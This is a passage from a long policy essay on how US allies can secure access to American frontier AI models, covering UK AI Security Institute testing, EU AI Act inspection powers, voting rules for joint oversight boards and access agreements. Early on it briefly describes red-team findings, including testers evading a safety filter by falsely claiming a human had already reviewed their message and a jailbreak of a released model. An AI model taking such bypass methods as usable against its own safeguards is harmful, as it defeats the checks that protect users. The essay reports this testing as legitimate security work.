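Each developer decides how much the testers see. OpenAI gave them unusually deep access in 2025, as it explained in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (CAISI is UK AISI's American counterpart). They received unreleased versions of its safeguards, a version of the model trained not to refuse requests, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. Some led OpenAI to fix the product itself, and others to retrain its filters or change how it enforced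 its policies.

This is probably the clearest public case of British findings changing a safeguard, although it rests on OpenAI's own account, which gives few details of the flaws. Anthropic described a similar experience that year. Government testers found that they could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed their message, and a more elaborate attack led the company to redesign its safeguards. Anthropic credited the British and American institutes together, so outsiders cannot tell how much the British contributed.

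Britain did not decide in either case whether the model was released, and no developer has publicly credited the institute with stopping a release. Testing before release also misses problems. RUSI points out that developers admit their evaluations are sensitive to noise and to the software surrounding the model. British testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers still found a jailbreak within days.

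The public learns little about which developers cooperate. After Google DeepMind let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, a written question in Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This discretion probably makes developers more willing to take part, but it also means that Parliament may not notice when one stops.

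### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, without first giving it to the British institute to test. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist to suit the administration.

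Anthropic did not explain why it had left the institute out. According to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, the company's announcement said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

OpenAI, however, let the institute test its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, mentioned this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, where he also acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. According to Mint, he wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" allowed it to test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

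On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

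The timing is still unclear. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the American decision to late September and says that Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Mythos 5.1 afterwards, but by then the model had been out for weeks. The request may have reached Anthropic long before Politico heard of it, or Anthropic may have decided on its own to hold the model back, perhaps because it guessed what Washington wanted. The official's claim of a uniform policy is consistent with the British test of Astra only if American testers had already finished with that model, which is possible.

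The companies could have refused the request, at the risk of annoying the White House. It was not a licence requirement like the one in June, although several later reports call it a ban. After the June directive, a request may have been enough to get them to comply.

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the *Telegraph*'s account that Narayan had lobbied privately for the reversal and that the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

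Narayan confirmed the change in a speech in London the next day. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers talked to technology executives. The institute was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the only public confirmation came from the British government. It is unclear whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

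When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### What the European Union can demand

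The European Union has a legal right to inspect models. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the act. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger to health, safety or society from the most capable models. It can demand access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code, and it can bring in independent experts.

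These duties apply to American and French companies alike if they place a model on the European market. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

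| | British AI Security Institute | EU AI Office and Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary arrangements with developers | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act |
| What it can demand | Nothing; it receives what a developer offers | Documents, information and access to the model |
| From whom | Any developer that agrees | Any provider with a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| When | Often before release | As a rule, once the model is on the market |
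| What follows a refusal | No penalty | A fine, and possibly limits on selling the model in the EU |

The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is when British access has been most useful. A model that only American organisations may use, such as Mythos 5.1 at its launch, probably falls outside the EU's powers under Articles 91 and 92. The EU's cybersecurity agency did receive the older Mythos 5 in September, as TNW reports, but through negotiation rather than under the act.

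Legal power may also make informal cooperation harder. RUSI says that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company has reason to worry that what it shows a regulator will later be used to fine it, but the British institute cannot issue fines. RUSI still prefers the European approach in one respect, because the EU publishes the legal basis for its access, while the American order of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold.

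If the United States required a licence before a developer could show its model to the AI Office, a developer without a licence would risk an EU fine if it refused to show the model and US criminal penalties if it agreed. It would probably obey US law. The Commission could then take the model off the European market, but European users would lose the service, as they did in June. The threat of removal might still influence a developer that earns a lot in Europe, but it is much less useful to a government whose main fear is losing the model.

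Britain could pass a similar law. Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### The Five Eyes statement from Sydney

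Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share intelligence as the Five Eyes. Their home affairs, interior and security ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, and *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026) gives their joint statement in full. The ministers agreed to cooperate more closely with industry, partly to secure "timely access to frontier models" for cyber defence and safe innovation. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for additional government scrutiny, and shared lessons from exercises in which each country had rehearsed its response to an AI-related crisis.

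The ministers did not specify who should get access or what counted as timely. They did not promise to warn each other before restricting a model or to hear an ally's objections. Less than a week later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations alone, and the statement gave the other four governments no grounds for complaint. The ministers also came from departments that could not settle the matter. In Washington the Commerce Department issues export licences, and the September request came from the National Cyber Director.

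The ministers' discussion of model characteristics may prove more useful than the sentence on access, although they recorded only that it took place. If the five governments agreed on what makes a model dangerous, an American restriction would be less likely to surprise the other four, who could check whether a particular model met the agreed criteria.

### Whether expertise earns influence

British ministers have long argued that the institute's skill gives the country influence beyond its size. After the institute showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, Liz Kendall, then the minister responsible, said that many other governments were "extremely interested in working with us", according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Developers benefit too, since skilled outsiders find faults their own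 staff have missed. The fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence that the institute can influence a developer's technical choices.

The evidence that it can influence Washington is much weaker. The administration restored access less than three weeks after the request became public. Narayan and the *Telegraph* attributed the reversal to lobbying and high-level meetings, and neither is reported to have credited the testers' findings. The quick reversal could still suggest that the administration valued British testing, and the institute's reputation may have made Narayan's case easier to argue. But a country with equally good testers and weaker ties to Washington might not have succeeded.

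Testers' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. NATO's ministers could study the same kinds of warheads for years, but a team that misses a generation of models will know less about the frontier than the developers' American testers. Such a team can practise on open-weight models without anyone's permission, though these may lack the abilities that matter most in the newest closed models.

A government afraid of losing access might also soften its findings or put off new laws. Britain has shown little sign of this so far. In the speech confirming that access had been restored, Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government would face a harder test if the institute's findings embarrassed the White House.

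Britain has responded to the dispute by spending more and widening its partnerships. The government announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits Britain and Canada to sharing information on frontier AI and exploring coordinated evaluations. Britain and Norway agreed in November to explore closer cooperation on testing. Together these countries can afford more specialists and check each other's results, but they would still need developers to give them models to test, and one American request to those developers could end access for all of them.

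Insight into a model can protect a partner even when it changes nobody's decision, because a government that learns before release what the model can do to its computer systems has time to repair them. The White House gave this reason for testing first, and it also explains why testing second puts a partner at a disadvantage. If American testers need three weeks, British hospitals and banks may have three weeks less to prepare before the model, or another like it, reaches an attacker.

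The history of the Nuclear Planning Group suggests that Britain will have most influence when the United States needs something from it. In 1979 the United States could not put missiles in Europe without European consent. But the United States has its own AI testers, so it would lose some expertise but no essential capability if Britain stopped testing.

A host state could make consultation more useful and still keep the final decision. It could promise to tell a partner's testers about a suspected flaw before restricting a model, except in an emergency, and to answer their assessment in writing. In June, that would have allowed the British testers to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Lutnick could still have restricted the model whatever they concluded, but he would have had to explain his reasons to them in writing.

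## Joint oversight boards: seats, votes and real power

A joint oversight board is a standing body in which the host state and its partners decide or review matters concerning a frontier AI system. British testers can tell Washington what they found in a model, but nobody has to put their findings to a vote. A board would give partners a formal role in the decision.

The value of a seat depends on who else is a member, what the board's remit covers, what information the host must give it, how many votes a decision needs, and what happens to a member that ignores a decision. A weakness in one of these can make the others useless. Suppose the G7 countries had had a joint oversight board in June 2026, with equal votes and full access to Anthropic's test results. If its remit had covered model safety but not export controls, its members could have discussed the jailbreak and still had no power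 over Lutnick's order.

The host may ignore an advisory board's opinion, but a governing board's decisions bind all its members, including the host. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group was advisory on the use of American weapons, even though senior ministers sat on it. A board can also do both. The Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020 makes binding rulings on whether particular posts stay online, but the company may reject its advice on general policy. A partner offered a seat should therefore ask, for each kind of decision, whether the host could proceed after losing the vote.

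### Intelsat under American control

In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a worldwide network by itself, but it chose to share one. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, explains this mainly by the Cold War. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success in space and influence in developing countries, and it expected a shared system to win more goodwill than a purely American one.

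Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to build a satellite network with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements that formed Intelsat, which would own the satellites. Comsat managed the system and cast the American vote, although the president appointed only three of the company's fifteen directors.

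Votes on Intelsat's governing committee depended on each country's expected share of long-distance telephone traffic. The formula also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii and Guam. The quotas signed in 1964 gave the United States 61 per cent, enough to keep its majority however many countries joined. Later members could receive at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the US share could fall no lower than 50.6 per cent. Forethought puts the original US quota at 60.1 per cent, which does not fit this arrangement because it could have fallen below half.

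The American majority was enough for ordinary business, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members had still not agreed after 60 days on the budget, a contract, a launch or the satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, exactly what the three non-European allies had. Britain, the largest European member, had 8.4 per cent, just too little to meet the requirement alone. The Europeans could delay such a decision for two months but could not block it if the other three allies sided with Washington. The United States had demanded seats for those three partly as a counterweight to Europe.

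Members took most decisions unanimously. This may mean that the allies had real influence before a vote, or that they saw little point in opposing a member with a veto.

### What the partners gained, and the terms of 1971

In exchange for their capital, the partners got satellite service, a financial return and the right to own the ground stations on their territory. They also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and those of their companies that matched competitors on price and quality could win contracts in proportion to the partners' investment. That condition limited the benefit, since American firms, chiefly Hughes, built the early satellites. American arms-export rules also kept some military technology from the organisation.

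European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was not good enough to make the threat believable. They accepted American control in 1964 in exchange for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later, when everyone expected the American lead to be smaller. Talks began in February 1969, the negotiators agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

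The new terms capped the American vote at 40 per cent, regardless of how much the country used the system, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. They also gave members a procedure for setting up regional satellite systems, which the interim terms had ruled out. On the new board of governors, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. The second route ended the American veto, because the United States now needed three other governors to join it in blocking a proposal.

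Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes keep a promise to share power. The United States gave up its majority although it still had the best satellites and nearly all the rockets available to its allies. But those rockets gave it power that the board could not vote to limit. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, NASA agreed to launch it only if they used it for experiments and did not sell its services. They accepted, and an American rocket launched it in December 1974.

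An interim agreement on AI could work out worse for the partners than Intelsat's did for its smaller members, who expected time to strengthen their position. Forethought points out that if American dominance in AI grows, Washington may have little reason to trade early control for less influence later. A partner that accepts poor terms now because the parties will renegotiate in five years is betting that it will have more to offer by then.

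### How 16 votes can be worth nothing

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power. On a hypothetical board, a host state has 52 votes and partners A, B and C have 16 each. If a decision needs a simple majority of 51 votes, the host can pass it alone. The partners have only 48 votes together, so they can neither pass a decision nor block one.

The Banzhaf index measures each member's voting power. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, used it in 1965 to criticise weighted voting in local government. The calculation considers every group of members with enough combined votes to win. A member is decisive in a group if the group would lose without it. A member's index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the total of these counts for all members.

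| Members voting yes | Number of such groups | Votes | Enough at 51? | Enough at 67? | Enough at 85? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 1 | 52 | Yes | No | No |
| Host and one partner | 3 | 68 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Host and two partners | 3 | 84 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Host and all three partners | 1 | 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One or more partners without the host | 7 | 16 to 48 | No | No | No |

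Under a simple majority rule, eight possible groups of members have enough votes to win. All eight need the host's votes and none depends on any one partner's, so the host has 100 per cent of the voting power.

Under a two-thirds rule, a decision needs 67 votes. Seven groups can now win, and the host is decisive in all of them. Partner A is decisive only in the group made up of the host and A, because any larger group would still win without A. The same is true of B and C, so each partner is decisive once. The host therefore has seven of the ten decisive positions, or 70 per cent, and each partner has one, or 10 per cent.

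If the rule requires 85 votes, the host and two partners fall one vote short with 84, so a proposal passes only if all four members vote for it. Each member therefore has a veto and 25 per cent of the power.

| Votes needed | What the host needs | Host's index | Each partner's index |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 51 or 52 | Nobody | 100% | 0% |
| 53 to 68 | One partner | 70% | 10% |
| 69 to 84 | Two partners | 40% | 20% |
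| 85 to 100 | All three partners | 25% | 25% |

Voting power changes in jumps as the threshold rises. Raising the requirement from 70 votes to 84 makes no difference to anyone, but raising it to 85 gives every partner a veto. Negotiators who argue over percentages without listing which groups of members can reach the threshold can easily spend their efforts on a worthless concession. In 1958, the founders of the European Economic Community gave Luxembourg a vote that could not affect whether a Commission proposal passed. Luxembourg had one of the Council's 17 votes, and such a proposal needed 12. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, and Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, so these five could never total exactly 11, the only number at which Luxembourg's vote would have decided the result.

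The index treats every group as equally likely to form, but in real alliances some groups are more likely than others. If partner A always votes with the host because it depends on the host's army, B and C have no power under a two-thirds rule. Even without such a partner, the host can approach all three and make a deal with whichever asks for least. The partners can prevent this by agreeing to vote together. A two-thirds majority then requires both the host's 52 votes and the bloc's 48, so each side has half the power, whereas the partners had 30 per cent between them when they voted separately. European governments negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat for a similar reason. However, a partner in a bloc may have to vote for a common position that it dislikes.

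### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models such a project on Intelsat and includes a draft treaty. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do essentially any mental work at least as well as people. The author calls the paper work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is the most specific of the four proposals considered here, so readers can check its voting rules.

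The project would have nine founding members: the five Five Eyes countries, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their role in the chip supply chain. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance in making chips, to improve the chance that China will join later. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to train them.

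Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", meaning those that had neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. It would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes.

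A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and what limits to place on the values it learns, such as preventing loyalty to a single country. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

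The omission could determine whether the partners have any power over major decisions. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67 per cent, barely enough for a major decision. Washington would need the support of nearly all of them or of countries that joined later. But company shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only the remaining 77, the American 52 would amount to 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to take every major decision alone. The condition in the summary would prevent this by requiring six of the nine founders to agree, so any four could block a decision.

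A smaller difficulty is that a founding country could have no seat on the board of governors, because a representative would require more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold only about 0.2 per cent.

Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, but an ordinary majority could give it, and the United States would have that majority. Partners would have some influence through the project's general safety policy, which would need two-thirds of the votes. The founders would also have technical vetoes through kill switches in the data centres and shares of the key to the encrypted weights. Any six founders could unlock the weights, even without the United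 States. American negotiators would probably object to that sooner than to any of the voting rules.

### Belfield's partnership, with consultation and an exit

Belfield doubts that the United States would accept binding votes. His 2024 paper describes a US-led public-private partnership in which allies and companies would share the cost of very large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. He considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted partly by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund, but thinks each could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to make the decisions and notify or consult the other partners, which would make any board in the partnership advisory.

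The allies' influence would come mainly from their ability to leave. They would first pay for a pilot project and then decide every one or two years whether to fund a larger cluster. A partner could raise its complaints before each payment. After paying, it would have much less influence, because the machines would be in the United States and American agencies would guard them. A partner that left would lose its investment and its source of new models.

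Belfield takes the F-35 fighter programme as his closest model. Partners' ranks reflect how much they pay and affect how much technology they receive and when. Turkey's experience shows the weakness of a partner's position. Turkey had put more than $1 billion into the programme, and its companies made over 900 parts. In 2019 the United States expelled it after it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system. American officials said the system's radar could help Russia learn to detect the F-35. The Pentagon went on buying Turkish parts while it found other suppliers, but Turkey never received an F-35. Washington had a serious reason and had warned Turkey, but Turkey had no vote on its expulsion.

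The form of access would affect whether a partner could still use the model after a quarrel with the host. Under one of Belfield's options, users in each country would use the model over the internet, and the host could cut them off. Under the other, licensed companies or agencies in each country would receive the weights and run the model themselves. A partner with its own copy could keep its hospitals running after leaving the arrangement, though inspectors would watch for misuse and the copy would become outdated.

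### Bostrom's shares in the developer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2025 that countries gain influence by buying shares in AI companies. Under his "open global investment" model, private developers would continue to build advanced AI under the host government's regulation, and investors anywhere could buy their shares. The host would strengthen corporate governance rules and protect foreign owners against expropriation. Governments could invest through pension or sovereign wealth funds. The model could begin without a treaty and, unlike a seat on an oversight board, would give countries that invest part of the profits.

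Shareholders have an indirect say, because they elect the directors, who appoint the managers who decide what to train and release. An investor with 2 per cent of the shares can ask questions and vote at a meeting but will rarely change the outcome. Some developers also limit what investors can control. At Anthropic, a separate trust with its own class of shares has the right to choose most of the directors.

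The events of June 2026 are a crude test. Singapore's state fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority had invested in Anthropic by early that year, and users in both countries lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The funds' stakes were small, but larger ones would not have allowed Anthropic to disobey the Commerce Department.

A host state can keep the final say over a company even when a foreign firm owns all of it. Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 for about $14.9 billion. As a condition, the American government received a "golden share", which lets it forbid certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected. An ally could ask for a golden share in an American AI developer, so that the company would need the ally's consent before withdrawing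 a service from its territory. This would protect the ally against a commercial decision by the company, but not against an order from the American government.

Bostrom sees the separation between company and state as a safeguard, because a dangerous project would need the support of both, while a government running its own project would need only its own. But the separation gives foreign partners little protection, since either the company or the host could end their access. Critics also object that the model would let founders and early investors keep enormous gains from a technology they had made more dangerous. Bostrom has answered that the host government could tax very large gains more heavily. The host would collect those taxes, so they would do little for a partner that could not afford many shares.

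### The forum backed by OpenAI

OpenAI's proposal changed considerably during 2026. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). One way to create it would be to connect CAISI, the American testing centre, with similar institutes abroad. White House officials had already indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

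After the Evian summit, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed "a US-led international forum" in the *Financial Times*. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) repeats the main passage. The forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), government representatives and independent experts would take part, and Altman said the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs".

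These passages set out no seats or voting rule. They also leave open who would decide whether a country had followed the rules, which matters most to a partner. The forum would govern access if its members decided by vote, but it would be only a list of trusted partners with a secretariat if Washington decided.

Altman pointed to aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models for the forum, but their powers are very different. The IAEA can inspect a nuclear plant and report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it cannot shut the plant down. International standards for banks have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Inspection would be harder for AI, as SiliconANGLE notes, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre during training.

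OpenAI went further on one point in September, when Lehane's (2026) *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* called for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". It named no international body that could order a company to slow or stop. Later that month OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* set out plans for common measurements and incident reports under American leadership. The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build their successors. According to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, the company's reason is that different national rules could make cross-border risks harder to deal with.

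NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the September standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory pre-release reviews or approval requirements. It lists India, Japan, Britain and France among the possible participants, but not China. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a single set of standards, which would cost it less than satisfying each country separately. It also supports compulsory safety rules in American law, so the proposal is not simply an attempt to avoid regulation. But a country that joined would get common tests and better information, with no vote on releases.

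### Who could block what

We can compare the four proposals by who could block a training run, a release or an attempt to cut off a partner.

| Proposal | Block a training run | Block a release | Block a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's project | The United States by vote; other founders through kill switches | The United States; partners with more than a third of the votes between them; or any four other founders if the founders' condition applies | The same members, if the project itself takes the decision; nobody, if the United States acts under its own law |
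| Belfield's partnership | The United States; partners can only refuse to pay for the next cluster | The United States | No partner |
| Bostrom's investment model | The company or the host government | The company or the host government | Shareholders with enough votes, if the company takes the decision; nobody, if the host orders it |
| OpenAI's forum | No international body named | No international body named | Nobody named; American law would still apply |

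Only Forethought's project gives partners a vote that could stop a release. Under the two-thirds rule alone, they would lose that power if companies bought nearly all the shares on sale and the project counted only the shares that carry votes. The founders' condition would protect the partners' power to stop a release, but the draft treaty omits it. No proposal lets partners use their votes to block an American export order. Even if a board controlled everything its own project does, the Commerce Department could still act against the company or the data centre.

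### Secrets, delay and accountability

Every new member adds people who might steal or leak secrets. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands jointly owned, and took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

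A board with limited membership and vetted staff need not add much risk, because governments can vote on a release after reading test results and safety reports, without holding the weights or knowing how the developer trained the model. Fuchs and Khan had access to the technical work, and neither sat on a governing board. Sharing the machines adds more risk. Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States under American guard, which protects them against theft but leaves the host in physical control. Forethought would put half the computing power in other founders' territory, which makes it harder for the host to take over the project but gives spies more targets.

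Joint decisions are also slow. Intelsat's members needed two years to agree on its interim terms, and the permanent ones took effect four years after talks on them opened. Developers now release several generations of models in that time. Once established, Intelsat avoided much delay by leaving daily operations to Comsat and requiring the larger majority for only fourteen kinds of decision. An AI board could likewise let the developer repair faults and run the service under rules the members had already approved. But its 60-day procedure would be too slow for a jailbreak, and any emergency power would go to whoever could act within hours, most likely the host or the developer. Forethought lists the risk of falling behind competitors among the main drawbacks of an international project.

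Voters would find such a board hard to control. A Dutch voter cannot remove the American governor and would rarely see the papers behind the board's decision. A Dutch minister could blame an unpopular result on the other members, and nobody outside the board could check this if the votes were secret. Americans would also object that foreign governments could block a decision by the president they had elected. Belfield relies on Congress and the courts to supervise his partnership, but they would do little for citizens of the other countries.

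National parliaments could fill part of this gap. Danish ministers must get a mandate from a parliamentary committee before they negotiate important matters in the Council of the European Union. A partner could require its governor to do the same before a major vote, and could give the committee's members security clearance. The board could publish each country's vote once it no longer needed to be secret. Getting a mandate would take time, so the process suits a decision to release weights better than an urgent security repair.

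### When the host ignores the board

The most serious objection to a joint board is that the host can lose a vote and carry on anyway. It has the developer, many of the machines and the police on its territory. Partners can object, stop paying or leave, but none of these restores a service that the host has switched off. Forethought's proposal includes kill switches and divided keys to guard against this possibility. They could stop the host from using the project's machines on its own, but they could not make it keep providing the service to a partner.

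A host can also disable a board without defying its decisions, by blocking appointments. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, needed three judges for each case. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 only one judge remained, so the body has been unable to hear appeals since. The founders of an AI board could guard against this by letting members stay until their successors take office and by allowing the board to meet when one country leaves its seat empty.

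If the host openly breaks a published rule it has signed, after losing a recorded vote, its partners can show that it broke its word, which they could not do in June 2026. That prospect may deter a government that wants to keep its allies' trust, but it is unlikely to stop one that believes a model is about to help an enemy.

A developer would have to obey the host state's law even if a board voted otherwise. If a board with a two-thirds rule had voted in June to keep Fable 5 available to its members, Anthropic's managers would still have faced criminal penalties for following the board and ignoring Lutnick's letter. The vote could have protected them only if Congress had already changed export law, for example by making any licence requirement for board members lapse after a few days unless the board approved it. Congress has loosened such controls for close allies before. Under legislation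 passed in 2023, the State Department exempted much of the defence trade with Britain and Australia from individual licences in 2024, though the exemption excludes a list of technologies.

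## Access agreements: what they can promise and who can enforce them

An access agreement is a contract or treaty that sets the terms on which a partner may use a system and the supplier may end that use. It gives the partner written promises about the service, but no seat or vote. Their value depends on who made them, because the developer runs the service but the host state can order the developer to stop.

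### Who has to sign

The easiest agreement to get is a contract with the developer. If the company raises its prices early or withdraws a model it promised to keep, an arbitrator can award damages. But contracts usually excuse a company from doing what the law forbids, so they give little protection against an export order. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey paper, point out that companies' plans for supplier failure had overlooked this risk in June. The law required Anthropic, which had not failed, to withdraw the models, and the company could do nothing to fix that.

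An agreement with the host state can limit the orders that state gives. But it does not oblige a private company to offer its model at a reasonable price, and a later law may override it. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to Tarapur, a nuclear power station near Bombay. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress barred such exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India protested that a new American law could not change an existing agreement. Under a 1982 compromise, France supplied the fuel instead.

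Most of the clauses a partner might want in an access agreement need both the developer and the host state to sign, because each controls a different part of what is promised. If all three signed, the developer could promise to provide the service, and the host state could promise to forbid it only on listed grounds. The partner would promise to protect the system and keep it from third countries. No government appears to have published such an agreement for a frontier model.

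| Clause | What the developer can promise | What only the host state can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Its own reasons for suspending a customer | The grounds for an export restriction |
| Notice | Warning before it retires a model | A delay before an order takes effect |
| Prior consultation | Talks about changes to the product | A hearing before it restricts the product |
| Parity | The same models on the same day as its customers at home | No licence requirement for the partner's users alone |
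| Exemptions | Priority for hospitals when capacity is short | A standing licence for named hospitals and cyber defenders |
| Local copy | The weights and technical support | Permission to export the weights, the chips and later updates |
| Remedies | Refunds and damages | Compensation for its own orders |

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments seek standing assurances like those used to secure supplies of energy and weapons. These would cover published criteria for restricting access, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. They also recommend writing notice and transition periods into contracts where suppliers will accept them. The events of June 2026 are a useful test of such clauses, but one episode cannot show how they would work in a different crisis.

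### Grounds, notice and consultation

Suppose an agreement in force in June had allowed restrictions only on a model that gave attackers an ability they could not get from models already on sale. An allied government could have cited Anthropic's finding that eight other models produced the same exploit, and asked Washington to lift the order or show different evidence. A clause that allowed restrictions "for reasons of national security" would not have given the ally this argument. The host state will want to keep some tests secret, but it could say publicly what type of ability justifies a restriction and show the test results to cleared officials.

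With 72 hours' notice, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have run until Monday evening, and customers could have moved their work to the older models that stayed available. Only the host state could have given that notice. Customers who bought the two models through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic as the supplier.

Three days' notice would also have given attackers three more days to use the jailbreak. A better clause would let the host state block a dangerous function immediately but require notice before withdrawing anything else. Under that clause, Anthropic might have refused all cybersecurity requests for a few weeks while hospitals kept summarising patient records.

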